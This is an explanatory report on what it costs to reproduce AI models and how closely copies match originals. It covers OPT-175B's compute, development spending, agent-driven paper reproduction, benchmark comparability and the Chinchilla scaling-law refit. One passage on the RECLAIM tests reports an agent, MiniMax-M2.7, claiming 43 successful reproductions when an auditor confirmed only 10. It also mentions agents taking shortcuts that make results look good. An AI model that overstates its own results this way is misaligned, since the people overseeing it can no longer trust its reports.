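OPT-175B had 175 billion parameters and was scheduled to train on 300 billion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, the same as for GPT-3. Meta's count was 4.3 × 10²³. The difference probably comes from a common way of saving memory, in which the program discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. This raises the factor of 6 to about 8.

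Meta reported a speed of 147 trillion operations a second on each of its 992 chips. At that speed, the run should have taken about 34 days:

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds

The training run actually lasted 63 days, from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Hardware failures and restarts from earlier checkpoints took up much of the extra time, and the chips may not always have run at full speed.

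The 34 days come to about 813,000 chip-hours, and the full 63 days to 1.5 million. At $1.50 an hour for an A100, a perfect run would cost $1.2 million, and Meta's actual run about $2.25 million. Meta's engineers estimated that an idle cluster costs $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the 63 days would cost $3.8 million, not counting the earlier false starts.

Someone repeating the run today would probably use newer chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Nvidia's H800 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, that training uses 15–35% of this capacity, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs would cost between $380,000 and $1.8 million. At 25% of capacity, the middle of the range, and $2 an hour, the cost would be about $700,000.

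The price had already fallen a lot by the time Meta trained its copy. Cottier attributes the fall to better value from chips, published information and open-source software. OpenAI's V100s had a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second and reportedly ran at 21% of it. Meta's A100s had a top speed of 312 trillion and ran at 47%. By these figures, each of Meta's chips did more than five times as much work per second, though developers don't all measure achieved speed in the same way.

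### Experiments cost more than the final run

The formula covers only a successful run. Developers also pay for small tests, failed runs and versions they never release, and Ai2 has published unusually detailed figures on these for Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that training and development took 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% of them for development. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and development about $13.7 million.

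Development took 68.5% of the computing for pre-training, where the final run is itself very large, and 97.5% for midtraining, because Ai2 tried many data mixtures before choosing one for a fairly short final run. Ai2's earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), covered models with fewer training stages, and development took only about half of their computing. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the added stages, since each has its own settings and data to test.

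Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at three companies. They compared each company's spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs for its released models.

| Developer | Computing for research and development | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
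| Ai2, for Olmo 3 | $17 million, at $2 per GPU-hour | 17.8% |

The companies' totals include basic research and models they never released, so they overstate what it takes to develop one model. OpenAI's total is also uncertain. Epoch AI says it estimated the total from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter's spending was only a projection. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and drops to about 12% without the company's video models. But Ai2 measured its own use directly and got a result in the same range.

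Experiments are expensive partly because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and Epoch AI notes that developers often need a lot of computing power to find out whether it will.

Small reproductions can follow the same pattern. DALL·E mini's experiments would have cost roughly five times as much as its final run.

### Data and staff

The cost of data ranges from almost nothing to more than everything else combined. Ai2 filtered its web pages for about $11,300 but also used 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate artificial training examples. Rebuilding DeepMind's data for OpenFold3 took about $15 million of the $17 million in donated computing. The Brown students and the DALL·E mini team kept this cost down by using text and pictures already on the web.

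Few groups have published what they spent on staff, but some have said how long the work took. Five engineers spent about three months on OPT-175B. If we assume each cost Meta $400,000 a year, their time cost about $500,000, less than a tenth of Cottier's estimate of the computing cost.

Labour can be the largest cost of a cheap copy. Connor Leahy put 200 hours into his copy of GPT-2. Even at €20 an hour, that time would have been worth €4,000, at least five times what he spent on test runs and data. As training GPT-2 has become cheaper, labour has become a larger share of the cost, because a run that costs less than $100 may still take weeks to prepare.

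### Which experiments a follower can skip

A team that copies a model doesn't have to test every idea its developers tried. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn from a leading company: reading its papers, hearing rumours, studying its models' behaviour, training on their outputs, or knowing that something is possible. Companies that are behind should therefore be able to use a larger share of their computing for final training runs.

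MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax may also have spent less on experiments by using distillation, since Anthropic said MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The work a follower can skip depends on what the developer published. If the hyperparameters are public, the follower can avoid much of the search for good settings, though Cottier guessed that knowing GPT-3's settings saved only about 8% of a copy's compute. If the finished dataset is public, the follower can also skip testing different data mixtures, which used nearly all of Ai2's compute for midtraining. For most developers, skipping these tests probably saves more than having the hyperparameters, but far fewer companies publish their data.

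Records of failed experiments, such as Meta's OPT logbook, also help because people reproducing a model can see what not to try. Google reports that the small team behind Marin 32B published "every experimental detour" along with its code and data recipes.

A team reproducing a model still has to test its own code on its own machines. Google had all of Ai2's files when it reproduced Olmo 3, but it couldn't have learned from them that its own data loader had a bug. A team with different chips may also need to change settings that worked for the original developer, as Meta did.

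Ai2's figures give a rough idea of the possible saving. The final runs for its 7-billion-parameter base model, including a first round of fine-tuning, took about 247,000 GPU-hours, or $490,000 at $2 an hour. If this model accounted for a proportional share of the development work, Ai2 used about $2.8 million of computing on the model as a whole. A team with every file could avoid most of the $2.3 million difference, minus the cost of its own tests. A team with only a short outline, like OpenAI's for Sora, would have to repeat much more of the work.

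### Who pays when several groups repeat the work

When a company keeps its code and data private, the outsiders who recreate them often rely on someone else to pay. Google provided free computing to the Brown students, Leahy and the DALL·E mini team, and CoreWeave did the same for EleutherAI. French taxpayers paid for BLOOM's computing, and drug companies supported OpenFold. A group without its own money can only reproduce models that someone with computing power wants reproduced.

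Several groups often pay for the same work. At least six built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, and Cottier counted 13 models like GPT-3 by September 2022. Some of this repetition was useful, because the ByteDance team found errors in DeepMind's description and different groups tried different improvements. But having several teams separately clean up the same protein records had little scientific value. OpenFold has now published its training data, so the next group won't have to spend $15 million rebuilding it.

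Repeated work also uses energy. Morrison and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 used 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and caused 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, including those from making the chips. The final runs used 1.9 GWh. The study's emissions figures imply that development used about 8.3 GWh and that generating data used most of the rest. Generating the electricity also consumed nearly 16 million litres of water. The emissions harm the public regardless of who pays for the chips.

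A group that repeated only the final runs for the 7-billion-parameter base model on similar equipment would use about 0.3 GWh, roughly a fortieth of what the whole Olmo 3 project used. Publishing a model's data and settings could therefore save far more energy than making its final run more efficient. The saving may be larger for reasoning models. The last stages of training for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as those for the ordinary assistant of the same size, mostly to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning.

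Nobody has added up the energy that developers use on duplicate models, and it is hard to decide which models count as duplicates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares how much electricity the chips used to pre-train several models of about the same size. Llama 2 7B took 74 megawatt-hours (MWh), the first OLMo 7B 104, OLMo 2 7B 131 and Llama 3.1 8B 1,022. All four learned English largely from web pages, but Llama 3.1 learned from much more text than Llama 2 and was a better model, so its developers were not just repeating old work.

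### How much labour AI agents can save

Much of the work in a reproduction is installing software, fixing errors and running experiments. AI agents, which can write and run code without step-by-step instructions, now do some of this well, especially when they have the original code.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can run a paper's published code and obtain its results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in the benchmark and found that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version. They also ran a small randomised experiment in which five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without.

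Attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with one. The real difference was probably larger, because five of the manual attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent needed no human help after the initial setup. The experiment measured time but not whether the results were correct, and all five participants were co-authors.

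The same study offers some evidence that the original code helps agents. Agents that found and fixed a fault in the code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that gave up on it and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents started again more often on harder tasks.

PaperBench is closer to the problem outsiders face with a closed model. Agents have to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and they get partial credit for completed steps. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, the best agent scored 21%. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 93, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*.

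In a separate trial, Qwen3.8-Max received a paper on choosing data to train reasoning models. Over about five days, it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six main results. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. Alibaba (2026) presents this as evidence that the model can develop new methods as well as reproduce existing ones.

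Agents do much worse when they must match a paper's exact result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, using the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. An AI auditor checked the logs to see whether the agents had really obtained each result.

The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights, and 27% of those released without weights. For papers without code, the highest success rate was 15%. The groups contained different papers, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and the strongest agents would probably do better.

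The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write their own version of the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Human reproducers make this mistake too. Agents were also unreliable judges of their own work. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 successful runs. Someone therefore still has to check the results, or pay for another AI system to do it.

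Papers leave out details, and reproducing one well requires working out which of them matter. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday to do this while a much larger coding agent wrote most of the code. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from a field it hadn't trained on, according to an AI judge whose rankings broadly agreed with those of human experts. It more often tested the mechanism behind a paper's claim and less often took shortcuts that made its results look good.

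*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) works with claims that a program can test, such as an error below 5%. These are much easier to check than a claim that a model writes good stories or makes realistic videos.

### The computing that agents can't replace

In the *RECLAIM* tests, an attempt cost $12.21 on average. GPU time made up 78% of that even though the experiments were small, so the agent cost less than $3.

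The experiments used far less computing than training a large language model. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 hours on one H100 chip, while the final runs for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter base model used over 2,500 times as much chip time. Falck and colleagues gave each agent an hour on a seventh of an H200 chip and asked the agent to scale down any experiment that didn't fit.

Hugging Face organised the largest test so far in the summer of 2026, when volunteers used agents to check papers from another conference, ICML. The organisers offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 applicants, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). At $2 an hour, that would pay for ten hours on an H100.

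Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. Many other results were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small. Some short experiments ended before an effect could appear. A scaled-down copy of OPT-175B could mislead an agent in the same way, because it might train smoothly with settings that cause problems when training the full-size model.

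Agents also tended to stop early on the most expensive tasks. In *RECLAIM*, only one of the 48 attempts in the group with the largest computing allowance succeeded, and the agents used 6.2% of the time available, so more chips wouldn't have helped them much. With a better agent, computing could become the main limit again. Even if an agent did all the engineering for free, training a model like GPT-3 would still cost several hundred thousand dollars, and someone would still have had to provide most of the $15 million in computing for OpenFold3's data.

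Agents can reduce the computing bill by catching bugs before a long run or finding a more efficient method. In March 2026, an AI system's experiments cut the training time for Karpathy's nanochat by about 11%. But when experiments take less human effort, developers may run more of them. Morrison and colleagues warn that automated research could further increase the energy used in development.

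## How closely reproductions match the originals

A copy can match its original in three ways. It may be trained with the same data, code and hyperparameters. It may get the same benchmark scores. Or it may behave like the original, giving similar answers to the same prompts and making the same mistakes.

Two models with equal scores can still behave differently. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but they miss none of the same questions, then on 40 questions one model is right and the other is wrong.

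| Original and copy | Same method? | Same scores? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Brown students' model | Partly: similar design, rebuilt data | On most test texts | Not shown |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B | Partly: similar design, different data | On most tasks | No: more toxic text |
| Imagen, DeepFloyd's IF | Partly: same basic design, different data | Yes, on one measure | Not shown |
| Sora, Open-Sora 2.0 | Unknown: OpenAI published only an outline | Nearly, on short clips | No: much shorter videos |
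| AlphaFold 3, OpenFold3-preview2 | Mostly, with rebuilt data | Nearly, on most types of molecule | Not shown |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, DAPO | Partly: altered formula, different data | Yes, on one mathematics test | Not shown |
| Olmo 3 7B, Google's MaxText run | Almost entirely | Yes | Not shown |

The most direct way to compare two models' behaviour is to give them the same text and see how much their predictions differ, as Google's team did with Olmo 3's untrained weights. This works best with both sets of weights, which outsiders rarely have. OpenAI and the Brown students eventually released theirs, so anyone could now compare their models.

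### Why equal scores can mislead

A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla on four times as much text as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was better at predicting Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 7.16 against 7.75. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that leaked test text might have exaggerated the improvement, and they gave more weight to tests where they thought leaks were less of a concern.

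The wording of the prompts matters too. On a reading test taken from school exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and GPT-3 46.8%, but Hoffmann and colleagues said the two scores weren't comparable because GPT-3's testers had used a different prompt format.

*How far behind are open models?* examined who had produced the scores on 17 benchmarks and found only six for which a single group had run every model in a comparable way. About 70% of its scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from the developers' own reports, and the number of worked examples in the prompts varied.

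Two careful testers can also get different scores for the same model. A reader of that analysis pointed out that the makers of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, had scored GPT-5.5 at 85%, while CAISI, a US government testing centre, got 79%. If one group tested an original and the other tested its copy, a six-point gap could come entirely from the testing. Bugs at the companies that host open models can also lower scores.

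The original may also change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and the June version about 122. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but anyone comparing a copy with "GPT-4" would have to specify the version.

Owners can withdraw a model altogether. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, a model for writing computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers access by application, but only for a limited time. If someone repeats one of those studies with a newer model and gets a different result, they can't tell whether the change of model or an error in the original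 paper caused it.

### Checking the Chinchilla law from a published chart

Outsiders can sometimes check a result without training anything. Before building Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to fit a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

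L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the training results.

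The paper charted the results of its individual runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) converted the chart to a format that lists each point's position and colour. The position gave each model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high errors, and refitted the formula.

| Value | DeepMind's fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
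|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

B changed the most, but its estimate is so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. The differences in E and β are too large to be explained by chance.

DeepMind's results were also implausibly precise. According to the law, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is the training compute and a = β/(α + β). DeepMind gave an 80% confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which is only 0.001 wide. The interval from the new fit was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so matching DeepMind's precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs:

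240 × 2,500 = 600,000

DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, explained the mistake on Twitter. The fitting program adjusts the five values in small steps and stops when a step brings too little improvement. The team had given it the average error over all the runs instead of the total, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so it stopped too soon. To calculate confidence intervals, the team had repeated the fit on 100 random samples of the data. Those fits also stopped near their starting values, so they all gave almost the same answer.

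Rounding caused most of the visible mismatch between the published law and the data. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file show a more precise 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded number makes the third term 13% too large, since (10¹¹)^0.0049 is about 1.13. The new fit was still clearly better after Besiroglu and colleagues corrected for the rounding.

The errors had a large effect on the law's estimate of the best balance between model size and training data. For Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the unrounded original values give an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The new values give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. This agrees with DeepMind's other two estimates of the best balance and with Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion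 parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The mistake also affects Cottier's estimate that a better-designed model could have predicted text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. His figures of 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens match what the rounded values give. With the new values, the same calculation gives about 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, which is 61% of GPT-3's compute rather than a third.

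Other researchers had also relied on the faulty values. *Chinchilla scaling*, Epoch AI's web version of the re-analysis, lists a study of the cost of running models, a study of the carbon footprint of training, and a small open model whose developers used the scaling law to choose its size.

The recovered data has since allowed further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper didn't match its descriptions of the networks. For all 50 models listed, a standard formula gave parameter counts that differed from the reported ones, by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law with three versions of the sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time, so the paper's main advice seems sound.

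The law is less reliable for predicting how well a much larger model will do. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts less accurately as the gap widens between the fitted runs and the predicted ones. Besiroglu and colleagues had also found a lot of uncertainty at large scales, with their fit allowing anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs or more.

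A chart can't show whether the training runs were sound. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain why the five excluded runs had such high errors. Finding out would require DeepMind's logs or new training runs.

### What a copy can reveal about the original

A successful reproduction shows that a method works, but not that the original developer used it. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the people reproducing the model may have made a mistake, as Connor Leahy probably did with GPT-2.

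Copies are most useful for learning how a type of model works. Researchers with their own training code can change one thing at a time and examine the model at each stage. For example, the discovery that DeepSeek's training formula favours long wrong answers applies to anyone who uses the formula, whether or not their model matches R1.

Using a copy to predict what the original would do is risky. OpenCLIP nearly matched OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet but improved more slowly with extra compute. A prediction of a larger OpenAI model's accuracy based on OpenCLIP would therefore probably have been too low.

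Researchers need the original model or its records to answer some questions. OPT-175B wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, so using it to estimate GPT-3's toxicity would give too high a figure. A copy trained on different text can't show which books the original memorised or whether the original's training data included the test questions.

### Catching up with closed models

Many reports on open models measure how long those models take to reach a score that a closed model has already achieved. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weights model and found the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

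Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report put the lag at two to five months, based on a ranking that combines several tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The gap varied a lot by task. On a software engineering test, two open models solved 69% of the tasks and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open models less than 10%.

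The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

Open models seem to be further behind on tests whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It suggests that developers of open models may train more heavily for public tests or may not remove all the test questions from their training data. But some of the private tests may favour closed models. OpenAI, for instance, paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems.

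Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes closed models as more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores. Closed labs may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

These lags don't measure how well or how quickly anyone can reproduce a closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but its developer, Moonshot, could have used different data and methods without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude. A developer can also narrow the gap by distilling a closed model.

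An accurate reproduction may do nothing to reduce the lag behind the best closed models. Google's MaxText run closely matched Olmo 3 7B, but that small model was already public and well behind them.

By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the leading closed models when it came out. That figure doesn't show how closely DeepSeek's training method resembled OpenAI's.
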